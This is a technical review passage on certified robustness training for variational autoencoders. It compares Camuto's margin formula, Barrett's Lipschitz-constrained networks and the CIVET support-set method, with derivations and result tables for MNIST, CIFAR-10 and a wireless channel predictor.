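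Their argument uses the encoder's noise. Let p be the probability that the noise alone, without any attack, leaves the reconstruction within distance r. An attack shifts the centre of the noise. The worst possible decoder is one whose acceptable codes fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the attack pushing straight towards that boundary. If the shift is k standard deviations, the probability of an acceptable reconstruction is still at least

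Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − k),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below x. This stays above one half as long as k is less than Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so the attack has to move the mean by at least two standard deviations.

To turn this into a limit on the input, Camuto and colleagues divide by the encoder's sensitivity:

margin ≥ (smallest σᵢ) × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J_μ‖_F.

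Here J_μ is the matrix of derivatives of the posterior mean with respect to the pixels, and ‖J_μ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With p = 0.977, a smallest standard deviation of 0.1 and a norm of 0.5, the margin is about 0.4. The decoder affects the margin only through p, which one can estimate by sampling codes and decoding them.

The formula does not give a sound certificate, because it treats the encoder as linear around the original image and assumes that the attack changes the mean but not the standard deviation. The linear treatment is exact for a ReLU encoder only if the margin stays within one linear piece. Camuto and colleagues compared the formula with margins they estimated numerically for five networks and 25 inputs per dataset, and judged it relatively tight even when the attack changed both the mean and the standard deviation.

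The formula suggests two ways to train a more robust VAE: more encoder noise or smaller encoder derivatives. Adding a constant of up to 1 to every standard deviation did widen the margins on MNIST. More noise also lowers p, though, and once p falls below one half the model fails the test even without an attack. Penalising the derivatives directly made the VAE worse as a generative model. Increasing the weight β on the KL term affects both quantities. Camuto and colleagues proved that the best posterior for a β-VAE is proportional to

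p(z) p(s | z)^(1/β),

which approaches the prior, with its standard deviation of 1, as β grows.

### Lipschitz limits built into the network

Barrett and colleagues replaced the local derivatives with Lipschitz constants that the network's design enforces, which removes the linear approximation. They also let the user choose the required probability q instead of fixing it at one half.

Suppose that the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's mean has constant b and its standard deviation has constant c, all for Euclidean distances. An adversary changes the image by a vector of length t. The VAE samples one code for the original image and another, independently, for the altered image. The means of the two posteriors are at most bt apart, and the expected squared distance between the codes is at most

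b²t² + (ct + 2‖σ‖)²,

where σ is the vector of standard deviations for the original image. The reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes are more than r/a apart.

The last step limits how often this happens. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with a probability of at most 1/k. It gives

P(change > r) ≤ a² [b²t² + (ct + 2‖σ‖)²] / r².

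Barrett and colleagues derive a second limit from the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard Gaussian values. The distribution's tail falls off exponentially, so this limit is better when the user requires a high probability. The method computes both limits and uses the better one.

If σ is the same for every input, Markov's inequality gives a margin that holds for all images:

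t = √((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

Every term on the right-hand side is known before training, so a developer can choose the guarantee first and then train the VAE. With a = b = 5, r = 8, q = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, which are among the settings Barrett and colleagues used on MNIST, the margin is 0.22, or about 0.008 per pixel. Raising a and b to 10 lowers it to 0.05. If a and b stay at 5 and q rises to 0.95, the margin from Markov's inequality falls to 0.06, but the chi-square limit still gives about 0.15.

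These guarantees are weak. A change of 8 in the reconstruction has a squared length of 64, well above the threshold of 40.97 that Dathathri and colleagues set for an MNIST decoder. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may often be relatively loose, and the margins they estimated with maximum damage attacks were always larger than the proved ones. Some of the looseness comes from the tail inequality. With ten equal and fixed standard deviations, each coordinate of the difference between two sampled codes has a variance of 2σ², but the chi-square derivation replaces this variance with 40σ².

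#### Enforcing the constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A three-layer network's constant is therefore at most 5 if each layer's constant is at most the cube root of 5, about 1.71. Barrett and colleagues enforce this limit with Björck orthonormalisation, which repeatedly adjusts a weight matrix until all its singular values equal 1. They then multiply the layer's output by 1.71.

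ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it would not break the limit, but it sets negative values to zero and so discards part of the signal's slope. This matters in a constrained network, whose slope is already limited. Barrett and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that divides the values into small groups and sorts each group in ascending order, keeping every value. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, because sorting the pair (y, 0) puts the larger value, ReLU(y), second.

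The margin that holds for all inputs requires the encoder's standard deviation to be fixed in advance, or at least to have an upper limit. For a single image, the method also works if the standard deviation varies. In one place, the paper prints the per-image formula with 4‖σ‖, where the derivation has 4‖σ‖².

The Lipschitz constants were useful only between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants degraded reconstructions too much, and larger ones left the networks about as robust as ordinary VAEs. The constrained networks also spread their codes much more widely than the prior, because a decoder with a constant of 5 can produce two images at distance 10 only from codes at least 2 apart. Codes drawn from the prior then fall where the decoder had little training. Increasing β reduced the spread.

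### Support sets

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training), which bounds the decoder over a region that contains most of the codes that any permitted input could produce. The method does not use Lipschitz constants.

The user chooses a probability δ, such as 0.05, with which the guarantee may fail. Each altered input has an error limit, which is the smallest value that the reconstruction error stays within with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case error in this setting is the largest such limit over all permitted inputs. Computing it directly would mean finding a quantile of the decoder's output distribution for infinitely many inputs.

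A support set S is a region of latent space to which every one of the possible latent distributions assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ. Let U be an upper bound on the decoder's error over all codes in S. The paper's first theorem states that the worst-case error is at most U, and the proof is short:

1. Take any permitted input. The code that the VAE samples for it lies in S with probability at least 1 − δ.
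2. Whenever the code lies in S, the reconstruction error is at most U.
3. The error is therefore at most U with probability at least 1 − δ, and this holds for every permitted input.

The decoder is deterministic, so any of the earlier verification methods can compute U. The theorem holds for every support set, but how useful the result is depends on the set. For example, the whole latent space is a valid support set but usually gives a worthless bound.

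The proof does not cover codes outside S, so with δ = 0.05, up to one reconstruction in twenty may have an error of any size. Decoding the posterior mean instead of a random code avoids this problem, because the sets CIVET builds contain the mean for every permitted input. The bound also holds if an adversary changes the code directly, as long as the new code stays in S.

### How wide the box has to be

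CIVET uses boxes as support sets because interval propagation can start from a box. It first passes the permitted inputs through the encoder to find a range [μ₁, μ₂] for each coordinate's mean and an upper limit σ₂ on its standard deviation. It then extends the range by the same distance on both sides:

[μ₁ − kσ₂, μ₂ + kσ₂].

The Gaussians most likely to fall outside this interval have the largest standard deviation and a mean at one end of the range. It is therefore enough to choose k so that these two Gaussians meet the requirement. For a single coordinate, this means

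Φ(k) + Φ(k + (μ₂ − μ₁)/σ₂) − 1 ≥ 1 − δ.

No simple formula gives the smallest k, but the left side grows with k, so a binary search finds it quickly.

If the encoder's output does not vary, so that μ₁ = μ₂ and σ is fixed, the condition for δ = 0.05 becomes 2Φ(k) − 1 ≥ 0.95, and the smallest k that satisfies it is the familiar 1.96. Xu and colleagues work through an example with means from 0 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. The search extends the range of means by 3.54 on each side, giving an interval from −3.54 to 4.54. Adding 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 on each side would also be sound, but the interval would be wider than necessary.

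The probabilities multiply across coordinates, so CIVET requires a probability of (1 − δ)^(1/d) in each of the d coordinates. For δ = 0.05 and 32 coordinates, this is 0.95^(1/32), or about 0.9984. The interval must then extend 3.16 standard deviations on each side, instead of 1.96 for a single coordinate. With 64 coordinates the distance is 3.35, so the width grows slowly as the code gets longer.

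Like those of a large latent box, this box's corners are far from the centre. In 32 dimensions they lie about 18 standard deviations away, although a ball with a radius of 6.8 standard deviations would also hold 95 per cent of codes. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work use zonotopes and other shapes as more precise support sets.

Training can tighten the final bound through both the decoder and the encoder. The decoder can become less sensitive within the box. The encoder can shrink the box by becoming less sensitive to changes in the input or by lowering its standard deviations, although the KL term penalizes small standard deviations.

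### Training on several boxes at once

A 95 per cent box includes rare codes, and interval bounds become looser as the box widens, so training on this box alone puts a lot of weight on codes that seldom occur. CIVET instead uses three nested boxes, with δ equal to 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05. The smallest box covers at least 65 per cent of the codes and receives a weight of 0.65. Each larger box receives a weight equal to the probability that it adds, which is 0.15 for both. If the error bounds for the three boxes are 2, 3 and 6, the loss is

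0.65 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.65.

The idea resembles numerical integration, and the result is closer to an average error than to a worst-case error. Xu and colleagues justify it with a one-dimensional Gaussian, where widening an interval from three to four standard deviations adds only 0.26 percentage points of probability. In 32 dimensions the three boxes differ much less in size, extending about 2.5, 2.7 and 3.2 standard deviations on each side when the mean is fixed.

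On CIFAR-10, training on the three boxes worked better than training on one. At an input radius of 8/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), training on the 95 per cent box alone gave a certified mean squared error of 0.0219 and an error of 0.0075 on unaltered images. Training on three boxes reduced these to 0.0153 and 0.0062. Both certified errors are for the 95 per cent box, so training on all three lowered that box's bound more than training on it alone did.

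The first 250 training batches use the ordinary loss. Over the next 250 batches, the input radius grows from zero to its full size, and the CIVET loss is added to the ordinary one from then on.

### Results on images

Xu and colleagues tested convolutional VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on MNIST and 64 on CIFAR-10. They compared CIVET with standard training and with adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images found by a gradient attack. They certified all the networks using interval propagation with δ = 0.05. They also attacked each network, once by changing its posterior and once with the maximum damage attack. The table shows results for whichever attack did more harm. All values are mean squared errors per pixel, averaged over the test set.

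| Dataset and input radius | Training | Unaltered | Stronger attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0340 |
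| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 0.0167 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, CIVET lowered the certified error by a factor of 16 compared with standard training, while the error on unaltered images rose by 17 per cent. The certified error summed over the 784 pixels is about 7 for CIVET and 112 for the standard network. The paper's text gives the standard network's certified error as 0.01426, but its table gives 0.1426. The figure in the text must be a misprint, because an attack produced an error of 0.0873 and a sound upper bound cannot be lower than that.

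For the CIVET networks, the certified bound is only 2 to 23 per cent above the error reached by the stronger attack, so both are probably close to the true worst-case error. The comparison is approximate because the bound covers 95 per cent of the sampled codes, while the attack figures are errors that were actually reached.

The gap is much larger for the adversarially trained networks. On MNIST at radius 0.1, their certified bound is more than six times the attack's result. CIVET does only moderately better than adversarial training under attack (0.0078 against 0.0102), but seven times better on the certified bound. Most of that sevenfold lead may therefore come from CIVET networks being easier to verify rather than more robust.

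CIVET had the lower error under the stronger attack in all four settings, although adversarial training did better against individual attacks in some of them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, the maximum damage attack produced an error of 0.0093 on the adversarially trained network and 0.0124 on the CIVET network. But the attack on the posterior produced an error of 0.0173 on the adversarially trained network. The maximum damage attack is designed to cause the largest possible damage, so it evidently stopped well short of the worst case on that network.

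Quality on unaltered images fell most in the same setting, where the error was 51 per cent higher than with standard training. Xu and colleagues reduced this increase with SABR, a method from classifier training. It searches for a harmful input, then computes bounds only for a small box around it, with a tenth of the full radius. In a preliminary test, the error on unaltered images fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151. The small box does not cover all permitted inputs, so the training loss is no longer sound. The guarantee still holds because only the final certificate has to be sound.

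### A wireless system

Xu and colleagues also trained FIRE, a VAE that helps a mobile base station direct its signals. This requires knowing how the radio channel to each phone distorts a transmission. Phones can measure the distortion and report it, but the reports use radio spectrum. FIRE instead predicts the channel to a phone from the signal the phone sends to the station. It therefore predicts a related quantity instead of reconstructing its input, but the support-set theorem still applies because it holds for any error measure.

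The results below are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better. The adversary could change the input by up to 25 per cent of its average amplitude.

| Training | No attack | Radio attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.79 dB | 10.16 dB | −2.35 dB |
| Adversarial | 17.40 dB | 14.09 dB | 3.17 dB |
| CIVET | 15.82 dB | 15.43 dB | 13.88 dB |

The prediction error has about 4 per cent of the true signal's energy at 13.88 dB and about 172 per cent at −2.35 dB, so the standard network's certificate allows errors larger than the signal. When there is no attack, CIVET performs about 2 dB worse than the standard network.

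The attack is weak evidence about the worst case. It uses a single perturbation for all inputs, which gives it less freedom than the certificate allows. It also reduced the standard network to 5.35 dB when limited to changing the input by 15 per cent, but only to 10.16 dB when the limit was 25 per cent. The larger limit allows every smaller perturbation, so the attack at 25 per cent cannot have been close to the best one. The standard network's true worst case could lie anywhere between −2.35 dB and 5.35 dB.

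### CIVET against Lipschitz networks

Xu and colleagues describe their method as the first certified training for VAEs without Lipschitz or fixed-variance constraints. They compared it with the networks of Barrett and colleagues. On MNIST, both methods used fully connected networks with 10 latent dimensions. The table again gives mean squared errors.

| Dataset and input radius | Lipschitz, unaltered | CIVET, unaltered | Lipschitz, certified | CIVET, certified |
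|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0038 | 0.0253 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112 | 0.0062 | 0.0267 | 0.0153 |

CIVET reconstructs unaltered images better in every row. The certified errors on MNIST are close, and at radius 0.3 the Lipschitz network's error is 4 per cent lower. The paper gives no error bars, so this difference may not mean much. Architecture had a larger effect than method, since CIVET's convolutional network reached 0.0274 at the same radius.

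The comparison probably understates what the Lipschitz networks can do. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.1 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8, more than ten times the margin of 0.22 in the earlier example, so the Lipschitz formula would give no useful guarantee at this radius. Xu and colleagues verified the networks with interval propagation, which gives loose bounds here because the networks' orthonormal weight matrices rotate the box at every layer. CIVET, unlike Lipschitz training, trains networks to keep this looseness small. The CIFAR-10 rows also use a convolutional design that Barrett and colleagues did not test.

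### Training for simple bounds, or verifying afterwards

On one A100 graphics processor, training a CIFAR-10 model for a radius of 8/255 took 45 minutes with the standard method, 68 with adversarial training, 73 with Lipschitz constraints and 296 with CIVET. Most of CIVET's extra time comes from passing three boxes through the decoder at each step; with a single box, it took 86 minutes.

The extra computation for certified training is needed only once. Each interval certificate then takes very little computation, whereas the semidefinite method of Dathathri and colleagues took up to 7 hours per image on an older processor. Certified training therefore takes far less computation overall if a developer can choose how to train the VAE and needs certificates for many inputs. However, the trained VAE reconstructs unaltered images less accurately, with mean squared error 17 to 51 per cent higher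 in reported results.

Certified training doesn't help someone who has to use an existing decoder, such as one with weights fixed by a compression standard. It also requires the developer to choose the type and size of the perturbation before training. A verifier can check a finished network over any region, including ones that nobody considered during training.

A stronger verifier might help most with the adversarially trained networks. They lost almost no quality on unaltered images, and the attacks did only moderate damage, but interval bounds proved little about them. The semidefinite method closed most of a similar gap for a classifier trained only against attacks. If it did as well on these VAEs, a developer could keep most of the image quality and still get a useful certificate.

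The support-set theorem makes this test possible because it applies to any trained VAE and any sound bound on the decoder, but the size of the box is an obstacle. Even with no change to the input, a 95 per cent support set for the 2020 MNIST decoder would be five to six times as wide as the box over which the semidefinite method could still certify half of the images.
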